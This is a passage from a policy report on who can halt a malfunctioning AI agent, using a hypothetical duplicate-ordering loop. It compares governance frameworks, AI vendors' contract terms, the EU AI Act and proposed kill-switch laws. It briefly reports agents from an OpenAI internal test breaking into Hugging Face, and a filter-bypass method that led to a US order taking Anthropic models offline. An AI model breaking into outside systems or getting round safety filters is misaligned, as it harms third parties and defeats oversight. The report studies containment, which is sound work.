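| Revoke its access | Retailer or platform accountable, depending on how one classifies the task | Agent Owner is accountable; nobody named to revoke access |
| Tell the supplier | Nobody | Nobody named |

It is unclear who is accountable for revoking access because two of CoSAI's activities fit the task. The retailer is accountable if cancelling the agent's token counts as identity and access management, but the platform, as the application developer, is accountable if it counts as managing the agent's connections to other services. The companies have to agree on which activity it is before they can apply a rule of one accountable party per activity. The retailer is the better choice because it can act without waiting for the platform.

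CoSAI's framework gives the model provider only a supporting role in the application's safety systems, so it would not require the provider to cut off the retailer's agent. That is reasonable when the fault is in one customer's software, but less so when the deployer is hostile, like the spies Anthropic found using Claude in 2025.

CoSAI's framework may also not cover the paper towel loop at all, because the coalition limits its work to security risks, such as unauthorised access, tampering and misuse, and excludes safety and hallucinations. The loop involves no attacker. But CoSAI evidently expects the framework to be useful for malfunctions too, since a post introducing it (CoSAI, 2026) applies it to a procurement agent that commits a financial firm to terms the agent had no authority to accept. In that example, the platform is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps,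 the application developer for the limits on what the agent may agree to, and the firm for its business rules and for deciding when a person must step in.

The supplier has no role in either framework. CoSAI lists eight kinds of participant and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix lists five, all of which help to build, supply, govern or use the AI system. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises that agents' use of tools across organisations creates problems that its older matrix does not cover. Hugging Face, GitHub and the maintainer of myNetwork would also have had no role, although they did much of the containment in July's incidents. A plan without such outsiders omits some of the people most likely to notice the harm and act first.

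### What other guidance leaves to the deployer

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Backslash Security describes this division as a shared responsibility model with a different owner for each layer, but Anthropic's post does not name any owners. It encourages customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent and where they let it operate. Anthropic's own products let users approve or block individual actions and interrupt a task. The post does not cover who should notify an outside service if the agent harms it.

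OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives more detailed advice on stopping an agent. It says that the person or organisation that deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". A platform that stores credentials must protect them and enforce the access they give, while the customer must set and check the limits. The guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, and advises customers to record who responds to an incident, how to stop the work and what has to happen before it resumes. It also recommends that a suspension send a warning to the systems the agent uses. If the retailer and supplier had connected their systems in this way, the supplier could have received an automatic warning. However, the guide appears to be written mainly for the customer's own systems.

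Singapore also holds the deployer responsible for the agent, under a voluntary framework its government announced on 22 January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The January version already advised organisations to clarify how they divide risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. IMDA, the agency that wrote the framework, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the revised version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a deployer that finds gaps in its contracts should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

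In the revised version, IMDA suggests an alert when an agent makes too many repeated tool calls within a set time, and a temporary halt for serious alerts until a person has reviewed them. In the paper towel case, if the retailer set the threshold at 20 orders an hour and made the halt automatic, the loop would stop after two minutes and 20 duplicates, whereas the supplier took 20 minutes to notice anything. A busy retailer might need a higher threshold, but even a threshold of 50 would end the loop in five minutes.

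IMDA also advises deployers to give users a human contact if an agent malfunctions. This helps a customer talking to a shop's chatbot, but a supplier that only receives an agent's orders is not clearly a user. The retailer could easily give the supplier the same phone number. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, limits the risk to outsiders by confining agents built into other companies' software to that software unless it approves an exception. Such a policy would have prevented the purchasing agent from connecting to the supplier until someone at the retailer had considered the connection.

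### Do these models pass risk to customers?

Critics of shared responsibility worry that the companies selling a technology also decide which failures count as the customer's. Cloud computing offers some support for this worry. In 2018, the research firm Gartner predicted that at least 99 per cent of cloud security failures through 2023 would be the customer's fault. McAfee (2020) reprinted this prediction in a white paper about its own cloud security product. The forecast depends on how fault is assigned. If a provider's confusing settings lead a customer to expose its data, the failure is the customer's under the usual cloud model, because the customer controls the settings.

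Tenable's *Unpacking the Shared Responsibility Model for Cloud Security*, a security company's blog post, reports that providers and customers struggle to tell who is responsible for what, especially in configuration, monitoring and permissions. All three also matter when someone has to stop an agent, so applying the cloud model to agents without clearer boundaries could reproduce its gaps.

Vendors also have a commercial interest in these frameworks. CoSAI tells them to expect faster sales and lower support costs from clear boundaries, and lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors. This is a reason to check the boundaries carefully, but it doesn't show that they are unfair. CoSAI holds application developers accountable for safety systems and model providers accountable for how easily hidden instructions can mislead their models, so neither risk passes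 to the customer.

The usual reply to the critics is that customers choose what an agent may do. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI paper, makes this point about an agent that can buy things. The deploying company could have required approval for each action, and the user could have withheld purchasing authority. In the paper towel example, the retailer could likewise have limited the agent to 200 cases a day or required a buyer to approve repeat orders. The retailer can fairly be expected to set such a limit because only it knows how many paper towels its shops need.

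That reply doesn't cover the software that misread the supplier's confirmations, because the retailer could neither inspect nor repair it. It also assumes that the platform offers suitable limits. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew a subscription it needs for its work. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's permissions, even though nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. To prevent this, the customer needs a control that depends on the agent's task. If the agent is a finished product, the platform would have to build that control. The customer should therefore answer for the limits it could have set, and the platform for defects and missing controls.

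*Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis by the technology outlet SiliconANGLE, proposes replacing shared responsibility with shared accountability. Like CoSAI, it distinguishes carrying out a task from answering for the result, and it treats liability for the cost as a separate matter for contracts and the law. It argues that customers can outsource tasks but not accountability for their own business, and that they should agree before deployment on who can stop an agent, who can reverse its actions and who can declare it safe to resume.

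Even this proposal makes coordinating containment a shared duty, so the companies would still have to decide who leads. They would also need a product that can carry out the halt. When SiliconANGLE asked the security company CrowdStrike about a kill switch, an executive said the company had no general one and limited agents' access instead. SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it covers sponsor its programmes or buy its research. This is a possible conflict of interest when it recommends giving security vendors a larger role, although it says the companies have no editorial control.

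### When a framework becomes binding

None of these frameworks is binding unless a contract or law adopts it. CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If the platform ignores the retailer's call, the retailer cannot enforce CoSAI's assignments merely because the platform's website mentions them.

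Certification can put some pressure on companies without a law. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) describes two levels offered by the Cloud Security Alliance. A company can publish its own assessment or have an outside auditor check it. A retailer could choose only audited platforms, but it should still ask what the certificate covers, because certificates differ on incident response. Bregkou reports that the matrix includes tests of how a company responds to AI incidents, while AIUC-1, a separate certification for AI agents, had no equivalent control in its version for the second quarter of 2026.

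CoSAI recommends writing its responsibility tables into vendor contracts during the first month of implementing the framework and testing coordination with vendors two months later. The retailer could use that test to find out how long the platform takes to stop an agent at night. It would have to invite the paper towel supplier separately, since CoSAI's plan covers only the companies that provide the AI system.

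## What do contracts oblige each company to do?

Most customers accept the standard terms that AI companies publish online instead of writing their own contracts. Those terms give the companies broad rights to cut off a customer but don't oblige them to do it. The terms also don't require anyone to warn an outsider such as the paper towel supplier.

### Three sets of published terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its models, including those that build products on them. They are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI has a services agreement for business customers. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and take priority if the two documents conflict. Google Cloud also combines general terms with rules for particular services.

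OpenAI and Google are agent platforms as well as model providers. OpenAI offers agents through ChatGPT, and Google sells a platform on which customers build their own.

The table compares the three companies' terms. An indemnity here is a promise to cover another party's losses from an outsider's legal claim. A liability cap limits how much one party to the contract can recover from the other.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
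|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 17 June 2025 | Services agreement, May 2025; service terms, 13 November 2026 | General terms, mid-2025; service-specific terms, 2026 |
| Grounds for suspending a customer | Risk to its services, breach of its policies or the law, sharply higher costs, or loss of a vendor it needs | Legal requirement, breach of the agreement, or a "Security Emergency" | Immediately, to protect its services or other customers, or for certain breaches; after 24 hours, for an uncorrected breach of its acceptable use policy |
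| Duty to suspend | None | None | None |
| What the customer must report | A compromised account, or an attack that may affect the services | Unauthorised access to the account or services | Unauthorised use of the services, account or password |
| Notice of a suspension | Reasonable efforts to notify in writing | Reasonable efforts to notify first, unless the matter is too urgent | Warning before a 24-hour suspension; reasons for an immediate one if the customer asks |
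| Logs and cooperation | Customer answers reasonable questions about its use | Each side cooperates when the other defends it against a claim | Google may log prompts to investigate suspected abuse |
| Company's indemnity to the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity to the company | Claims over its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims over its applications, content or prohibited uses | Claims over its applications, data or prohibited uses |
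| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months; $5,000 for free services |

Two of these agreements have newer versions. OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary, describes the same cap and similar grounds for suspension in the new version, though other details may have changed. Google revised its general terms on 12 October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that the revision explicitly applies Google's use restrictions to AI agents and extends the customer's indemnity to breaches involving them.

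### The right to suspend

All three companies say they "may" suspend a customer, but none promises to. OpenAI says explicitly that it may review, refuse or remove outside applications that people connect to ChatGPT, but "will have no obligation to" do so. This is understandable, since a model provider that promised to stop every harmful agent could face a claim for each one it missed, and might start cutting off customers on weak evidence.

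OpenAI's rights are more useful than Anthropic's in the paper towel case. OpenAI defines a security emergency broadly enough to include a credible risk of harm to a third party, and hundreds of unwanted orders could well pose that risk. Anthropic's grounds fit less well, because the loop does not threaten its services and does not obviously breach its policies. Anthropic could end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, but at ten orders a minute the agent could place another 432,000 in that time.

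Google Cloud may act immediately to protect another of its customers, so the supplier's position could depend on whether it also uses Google Cloud. If it doesn't, Google might have to treat the loop as a breach of its acceptable use policy and give the customer 24 hours to correct it, during which the loop could place 14,400 more orders. Google could probably avoid the wait, because a breach of that policy also breaches a separate list of restrictions, and Google may suspend a customer at once for breaching those.

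Companies use these powers quickly to protect themselves, but a provider has less reason to hurry when the harm falls on an outsider. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third party tools* reports that Google blocked some subscribers without warning, and that some also lost access to linked services such as Gmail. A Google engineer said that malicious use had badly degraded the company's coding service.

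Anthropic accepts no liability to a customer for the consequences of a suspension, so it risks little more than lost fees and an angry customer if it halts an agent by mistake. It also risks little under the contract if it leaves a harmful agent running.

OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem. It can also ask a business customer to suspend a single user's account, and can suspend the account itself if the customer is slow to act. But the platform might send every retailer's requests under one account, and suspending that account would cut off all of them.

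### What each company has to report

The customer's reporting duties in all three sets of terms concern intruders and attacks. If someone steals the platform's key to the model provider's service, the platform has to report it promptly. The purchasing agent uses a valid key for its intended purpose, so the platform has nothing to report under these clauses, even if it knows that the supplier is receiving ten duplicates a minute.

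Reports in the other direction mostly come under a data-processing agreement, which sets out how one company handles personal data on another's behalf. All three companies include one in their terms. These agreements normally require the company holding the data to tell its customer about a breach, as data protection law often does too. If someone stole the retailer's staff records from the platform, the platform should tell the retailer. The duplicate orders expose no personal data, so the agreement doesn't require anyone to tell the supplier about them. Google Cloud applies its data-processing terms to its own agent services but not to the outside services that agents connect to, such as the supplier's ordering system.

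Confidentiality clauses can make it harder to warn others. Anthropic treats customers' inputs and its models' outputs as the customer's confidential information, which it may share with its own staff and advisers or when the law requires it. If the supplier asked what the agent was trying to do, Anthropic would probably need the platform's permission to answer in any detail. OpenAI has more freedom to share. Once it has suspended or terminated a customer, it may share information about abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party. However, a faulty loop may not count as abuse, and OpenAI is still not obliged to tell anyone.

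### From the model provider to the retailer

Suppose an independent software company runs the purchasing agent on OpenAI's model. The software company is OpenAI's customer, and the retailer is one of the software company's end users. OpenAI has no contract with the retailer, so it relies on a flow-down clause, which obliges a company to impose its supplier's conditions on its own customers. The software company promises OpenAI that it will not violate other people's rights or "permit" its users to do so. xAI (2025) likewise makes the business customer responsible for every end user, and xAI has no direct contract with those users.

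ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, advises platforms to put the model provider's requirements into terms their customers can understand. It also recommends filtering, monitoring and audit logs, because a platform can hardly enforce those requirements without knowing how its customers use the model.

A flow-down clause can come close to imposing a duty to stop an agent. If the platform knowingly let the retailer's agent keep violating the supplier's rights, it would arguably be permitting the violation and breaching its contract with OpenAI. But only OpenAI could object to that breach, and it might not know about the orders. The platform could also argue that duplicate orders are a nuisance and don't violate anyone's rights.

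The platform's contract with the retailer would probably make the retailer responsible for the agent. Google Cloud's terms, dated 8 April 2025, make customers "solely responsible" for what their agents do (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers decide which systems an agent may enter and must supervise it to avoid harm. It is reasonable to expect the retailer to choose the systems and set a purchase limit. Sole responsibility is harder to justify when the platform's software misreads the supplier's confirmations, because the retailer can neither see nor repair that fault.

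OpenAI makes users responsible for their agents' purchases and tells them to report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider, but does not mention contacting the seller. If the retailer orders paper towels and pays at the end of the month, its bank would have no payment to stop while the supplier packs the order.

### Where the losses go

Suppose the duplicate orders cost the supplier $40,000 in handling and transport, which it recovers from the retailer under their sales contract. The retailer pays the platform $500 a month. If the platform's contract has the same kind of cap as the three in the table, the retailer can recover at most $6,000 and loses the remaining $34,000, even if the platform's software caused the whole problem. Contracts like these usually exclude indirect losses as well, so the retailer could not claim the profit it lost while its shops were short of other goods.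 OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but an ordinary software fault would rarely count as either.

The supplier might instead sue the model provider. If the provider were OpenAI, the platform would have to cover OpenAI's losses, because the claim relates to an application the platform built. OpenAI's indemnity to the platform would not help, since it covers only intellectual property claims. All three companies' terms exclude indemnities from the liability cap, so the platform could owe far more than it had paid for the model.

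Google Cloud indemnifies customers against some copyright and similar claims over "Generated Output", such as text or images. This indemnity does not cover an agent's actions, because Google does not count them as output.

These arrangements shift the cost of an agent's mistakes from the model provider towards the businesses that build and use the agent. But a liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it does not limit what an injured outsider may be able to claim.

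### Why the supplier cannot enforce these promises

Courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the companies that signed it meant to give the outsider that right. OpenAI rules this out by stating that its agreement has no intended third-party beneficiaries. Google Cloud's general terms give third parties no benefits except where expressly stated, and Anthropic's are for the benefit of the parties and their permitted successors. Even if the platform had clearly broken a promise to OpenAI, the supplier would normally have to persuade OpenAI to act on it.

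The supplier's own terms of use are more helpful, because the agent places its orders through the retailer's account. The supplier can make the retailer responsible for everything done through that account, just as the AI companies do with their customers. It can also limit automated orders and reserve the right to cancel duplicates and to block an account without notice. Such terms would settle whether the supplier may refuse the orders, and could support a claim for its handling costs.

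The supplier's terms would not oblige the platform to stop the agent, since the platform has not agreed to them. The supplier could change this by requiring software companies to accept a developer agreement before they connect through OAuth. It would then have a direct contract with the platform and could ask for an emergency contact and a promise to halt faulty sessions. Alternatively, it could let the retailer connect an agent only if the retailer had obtained those commitments from its platform.

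Neither method helps against an agent that breaks in without an account, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The operator of such an agent may never have agreed to any of the victim's terms.

### Clauses that would close the gaps

Five clauses would make it much easier for the supplier to get the agent stopped. The table's middle column gives the closest term that one of the three companies has published, and the last column gives a proposal.

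| Clause | Closest published term | Proposed version |
|---|---|---|
| Named emergency contact | Google requires customers who mainly run marketplaces or host others' content to keep a public channel for complaints | The platform keeps a person on call who can pause a session |
| Time limit for halting | Google gives a customer 24 hours to correct a policy breach | The platform pauses the session within 15 minutes of a credible report |
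| Authority to act without approval | All three companies may suspend a customer without its consent | The retailer authorises the platform in advance to pause its agent when an affected service reports harm |
| Log preservation | OpenAI's earlier terms required a customer or OpenAI to preserve relevant content when seeking an indemnity | Each company keeps its records of the incident for 90 days |
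| Protection for a good-faith halt | Anthropic is not liable to a customer for a suspension | The same protection covers the platform, and the supplier if it blocks the account |

The proposed versions do not appear in any of the three companies' published terms, ISACA's advice on flow-down terms, or CoSAI's responsibility tables.

The companies publish addresses for formal notices, but these are unsuitable for an emergency. Anthropic treats a notice as effective only on receipt, while Google Cloud treats one as received when the sender sends the email. These rules help settle legal disputes about dates, but neither requires a person to read the message at night or gives the reader power to stop anything.

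With a contact and a 15-minute limit, a supplier that reported the duplicates at minute 20 would receive at most 350 orders, compared with 800 when it had to go through the retailer. The time limit should apply only to pausing the affected session, since nobody could promise to find and fix every fault in 15 minutes. The platform could check the report against its own logs during the pause.

Without the retailer's advance authorisation, the platform may worry about interrupting a customer's business. Even with it, the platform would need protection from liability if it paused the agent on reasonable evidence that turned out to be wrong. That protection should apply only if the platform keeps the halt narrow and restores service promptly, as OpenAI already promises to try to do. Otherwise, the platform could carelessly shut down the retailer's other agents without compensating the retailer.

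Log preservation needs its own clause because privacy terms often require deletion. Google Cloud promises not to keep prompts outside the customer's account for longer than it needs to produce a response, unless the customer agrees. Anthropic must destroy a customer's confidential information on request, apart from backups and anything the law requires it to keep. These protections are sensible in ordinary use, but after an incident they could remove the evidence of what the agent did. A preservation clause could cover only the affected session and leave other customers' data alone.

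OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of its services agreement, came closer to such a clause. A party that wanted the other to defend it against a claim had to cooperate, including by "preserving and sharing the applicable Customer Content". The May 2025 agreement keeps the duty to cooperate but drops those words. Even the old wording would not have helped the supplier before it made a legal claim.

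The supplier would also need a right to enforce the clauses on contact and halting. The platform and retailer could grant this right in their contract without letting outsiders enforce the rest of it.

### Why small deployers can rarely negotiate

A small retailer usually accepts an AI company's terms by clicking a button. OpenAI declares any conditions in a customer's purchase order "null and void", so the retailer cannot secure a 15-minute halt by writing it into its order. An order form signed by both sides takes priority over OpenAI's standard agreement, and Google Cloud has separate signed agreements for some customers. A large bank may be able to get special terms this way. For a retailer paying $500 a month for its agent, the legal fees alone for negotiating such terms could exceed a year's payments.

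The AI company also has practical reasons to refuse a custom response deadline. Promising to answer one customer within 15 minutes requires staff at all hours, and different deadlines for thousands of customers would be hard to manage in an emergency. Anthropic can generally change its standard terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later. If the new terms are worse for the retailer, its main remedy is to stop using the service.

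OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require its subcontractors to maintain administrative, technical and physical safeguards for every system that handles confidential data. OpenAI can set such conditions as a buyer because the subcontractors want its business, whereas most of its own customers have to accept the protection it offers.

The retailer can get the most useful clauses from the platform without the model provider's agreement, because the platform can pause its own program and answer calls itself. A small platform competing for customers may also be more willing to negotiate than a large AI company. If enough retailers asked through a trade association, the platform could put one emergency procedure in its standard contract and spread the cost of staffing it across its customers.

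Small businesses get data-breach terms in their data-processing agreements without negotiating, partly because EU data protection law prescribes much of what those agreements must contain. Lawmakers could require a few containment clauses in the same way, which would give the supplier some protection even if the retailer did not think to ask for it.

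## Who must stop an agent by law, and who can order it stopped?

Few laws require anyone to stop a running AI agent, and few let an official order one stopped. The EU's AI Act has several rules on stopping AI systems, but the central ones cover only high-risk systems and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States has no specific power to order an agent stopped, although its government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 by other means. The paper towel supplier can therefore expect little help from the authorities and needs to know what it may do on its own.

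### Duties and powers in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that a human overseer can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". The deployer chooses the overseer. The Act does not define a safe state, which is a problem for agents because they leave work in progress. The purchasing agent might count as safely halted when its program stops, or only once somebody has emptied the platform's queue of 50 orders. Perez notes that no public authority has power over the button.

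Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer judges whether the risk is great enough, and relies on instructions that the provider wrote. Suspending its own use leaves the system running for every other customer.

Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system once the provider has reason to think the system breaches the Act. If an agent met every requirement of the Act and still did damage, Article 20 would not oblige the provider to disable it.

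Each EU country's market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, could still step in. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must tell the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and must act itself if the company does not. The authority may set a shorter deadline, but 15 working days is three weeks, in which the purchasing agent could place 302,400 orders. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is dangerous anyway, and Article 83 covers formal faults such as missing documents. These powers mainly concern whether a product may stay on the market. They apply to a running system only because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of it.

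Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to the model an agent runs on. The power is better suited to removing a dangerous model from the market than to stopping one agent stuck in a retry loop. It also fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, because those agents came from an internal test, not a product on the market.

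### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under EU law. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk, but one that buys paper towels is not, even on the same platform and model.

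The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product category. Systems that companies use solely for convenience, automation or efficiency and that do not affect safety no longer count as safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still do. An agent that books maintenance visits for a hospital scanner would probably fall outside the category, while one that sets the scanner's radiation dose would fall inside it.

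The Omnibus also delayed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act's general starting date, in *Article 113*, is still 2 August 2026.

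| Article | Who acts | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider of the system | A built-in way for the deployer's overseer to stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | Provider of the system | Duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Duty to suspend its own use of a risky system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
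| 79 to 83 | Public authority | Power to order correction, withdrawal or recall | August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | Power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | August 2026 |

The authorities received their powers more than a year before most of the duties they are supposed to enforce take effect. No company has to provide a stop button until December 2027, so before then an authority can hardly order a company to add one.

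Which regulator enforces the law depends on who made the agent. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of enforcement for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent would normally come under the AI Office, while an independent platform's agent would come under a national authority. A retailer using ChatGPT Agent would answer to its national authority, so two regulators might have to deal with one incident. If the national authority suspects OpenAI of a breach, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

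However, the AI Office can order a company to keep data and documents, which could preserve logs that contracts often require companies to delete.

### How Article 25 moves duties to another company

Suppose the retailer adapts its purchasing agent to rank job applicants. That purpose is high-risk, so the retailer replaces the platform as the system's provider under Article 25. A company also takes over as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. From December 2027, the retailer would have to supply the stop function and disable the agent if it breached the Act, although the agent would still run on the platform's servers.

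The platform would have to help the retailer comply. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documents, a list of known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. These duties do not require the platform to halt the agent when the retailer asks. The platform can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

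The retailer could still stop giving the agent work and withdraw its credentials. It would also need a written agreement with the suppliers of the system's parts, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. It could ask for that agreement to include an emergency halt, but the Act does not require one. The transfer of the provider's duties is therefore most dangerous for a small company that changes an agent's purpose without realising that it has taken them on.

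### Seven binding laws among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only three, the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's, apply to an AI system in operation. The others require stopping a service or ending somebody's right to use a system. One of the Chinese regulations, for example, requires companies offering human-like chat services to limit or stop the service if they discover a major security threat.

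The proportion depends partly on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty entries are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the proportion seven out of 28. Another five are companies' own policies and commitments, which one would not expect to contain binding law.

Perez also leaves out laws on particular activities, such as driving, some of which include strong powers to stop an agent. In Texas, the state must suspend, cancel or restrict a self-driving vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is unsafe. Governments and courts do use general powers of this kind. In Perez's incident study, government orders account for 58 of the 241 stops and court orders for 41. But the purchasing agent, like other ordinary business agents, needs no permit that an agency could suspend, so it falls into the gap Perez describes.

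Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is clearer than the EU's about who acts in an emergency. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly. These companies usually have the technical means to stop it. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help. The drawback is that the retailer would have no duty under Article 12 to switch off its own agent, even if it could do so sooner than the developer or provider. State agencies can order a suspension whenever necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

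Since 2020, Korea's "emergency shutdown" provision has let the head of any central government agency ask a company that develops, uses or supplies the technology to shut it down to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. An agency can therefore act on the danger without proving a breach or relying on the company's own assessment.

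But the Korean minister responsible can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could ask a company to use one it was never required to build. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated body manages it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides funding for research into how to make the shutdown work, which supports this doubt.

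### The United States has no dedicated stopping power

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but neither lets an official interrupt a model. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the damage. In September, the president and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits that has no provision for halting a system.

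The only binding American rule for stopping an AI system in Perez's survey is a narrow one in California's AI Transparency Act. If a business customer changes an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must cancel the customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must then stop using the system. The rule would not cover an agent that floods a supplier with orders, for example.

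### How an export order took two models offline

The US government nevertheless halted two models in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

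The government cited a method of bypassing the filters, but disclosed no specific national security finding. It has not published the order, so Perez's description relies on Anthropic's statement and press reports. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic then trained a new filter to block the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

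The June export order quickly halted a model that one company ran on servers it controlled. Export rules would be a poor way to halt a single harmful agent, however, because they govern who may have a technology, and an emergency order needs to identify the activity that must stop. The June order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access.

Perez proposes a dedicated emergency power over the companies that host models, supply computing or connect agents to their tools. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, limit the disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. If the June order had met these terms, Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix, and could have challenged the reasons.

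### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create a federal power to order AI systems stopped. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the bill on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

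The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with computing power above a set threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. An order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which the EU's and Korea's rules on stopping AI systems do not require.

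The bill would not help the paper towel supplier. The secretary could act only after an incident that met the bill's definition, and its sponsors have catastrophic harm in mind. The bill also targets developers, so a platform that runs agents on another company's model would not have to build anything.

Perez reported on 4 October that the bill had not advanced beyond a House subcommittee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

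California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have placed a shutdown requirement on developers and a similar one on some operators of large computing clusters. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill did not empower an official to order a shutdown. Perez describes the AI Kill Switch Act as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running system.

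### What an affected service may do in its own systems

The paper towel supplier can usually refuse the orders itself, but a service that blocks an agent may have to defend the block in court. LinkedIn had to do so after it blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn users' profiles. hiQ won a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order) against the block, and an appeals court upheld it twice. LinkedIn prevailed after more than five years, through its terms of use and a settlement. The supplier runs much less risk because it has an obvious reason to refuse duplicate orders and is not shutting out a competitor.

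If blocking fails, the supplier can ask a court for an injunction against whoever runs the agent. In 2000, eBay obtained one against Bidder's Edge, whose software kept copying eBay's listings despite technical blocks. The court treated the copying as interference with eBay's property. Three years later, California's highest court held that this type of claim does not cover electronic messages that neither damage a computer nor impair how it works. A claim over the paper towel orders might fail that test, because the harm is in the warehouse and 600 orders an hour would hardly slow a modern ordering system.

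A victim may be able to get an injunction without knowing the operator's name. Perez cites an English case in which the court granted an injunction to stop unidentified people from distributing stolen intimate images. Hugging Face might have sought a similar order in July, but OpenAI could not have obeyed it until someone identified OpenAI as the operator.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

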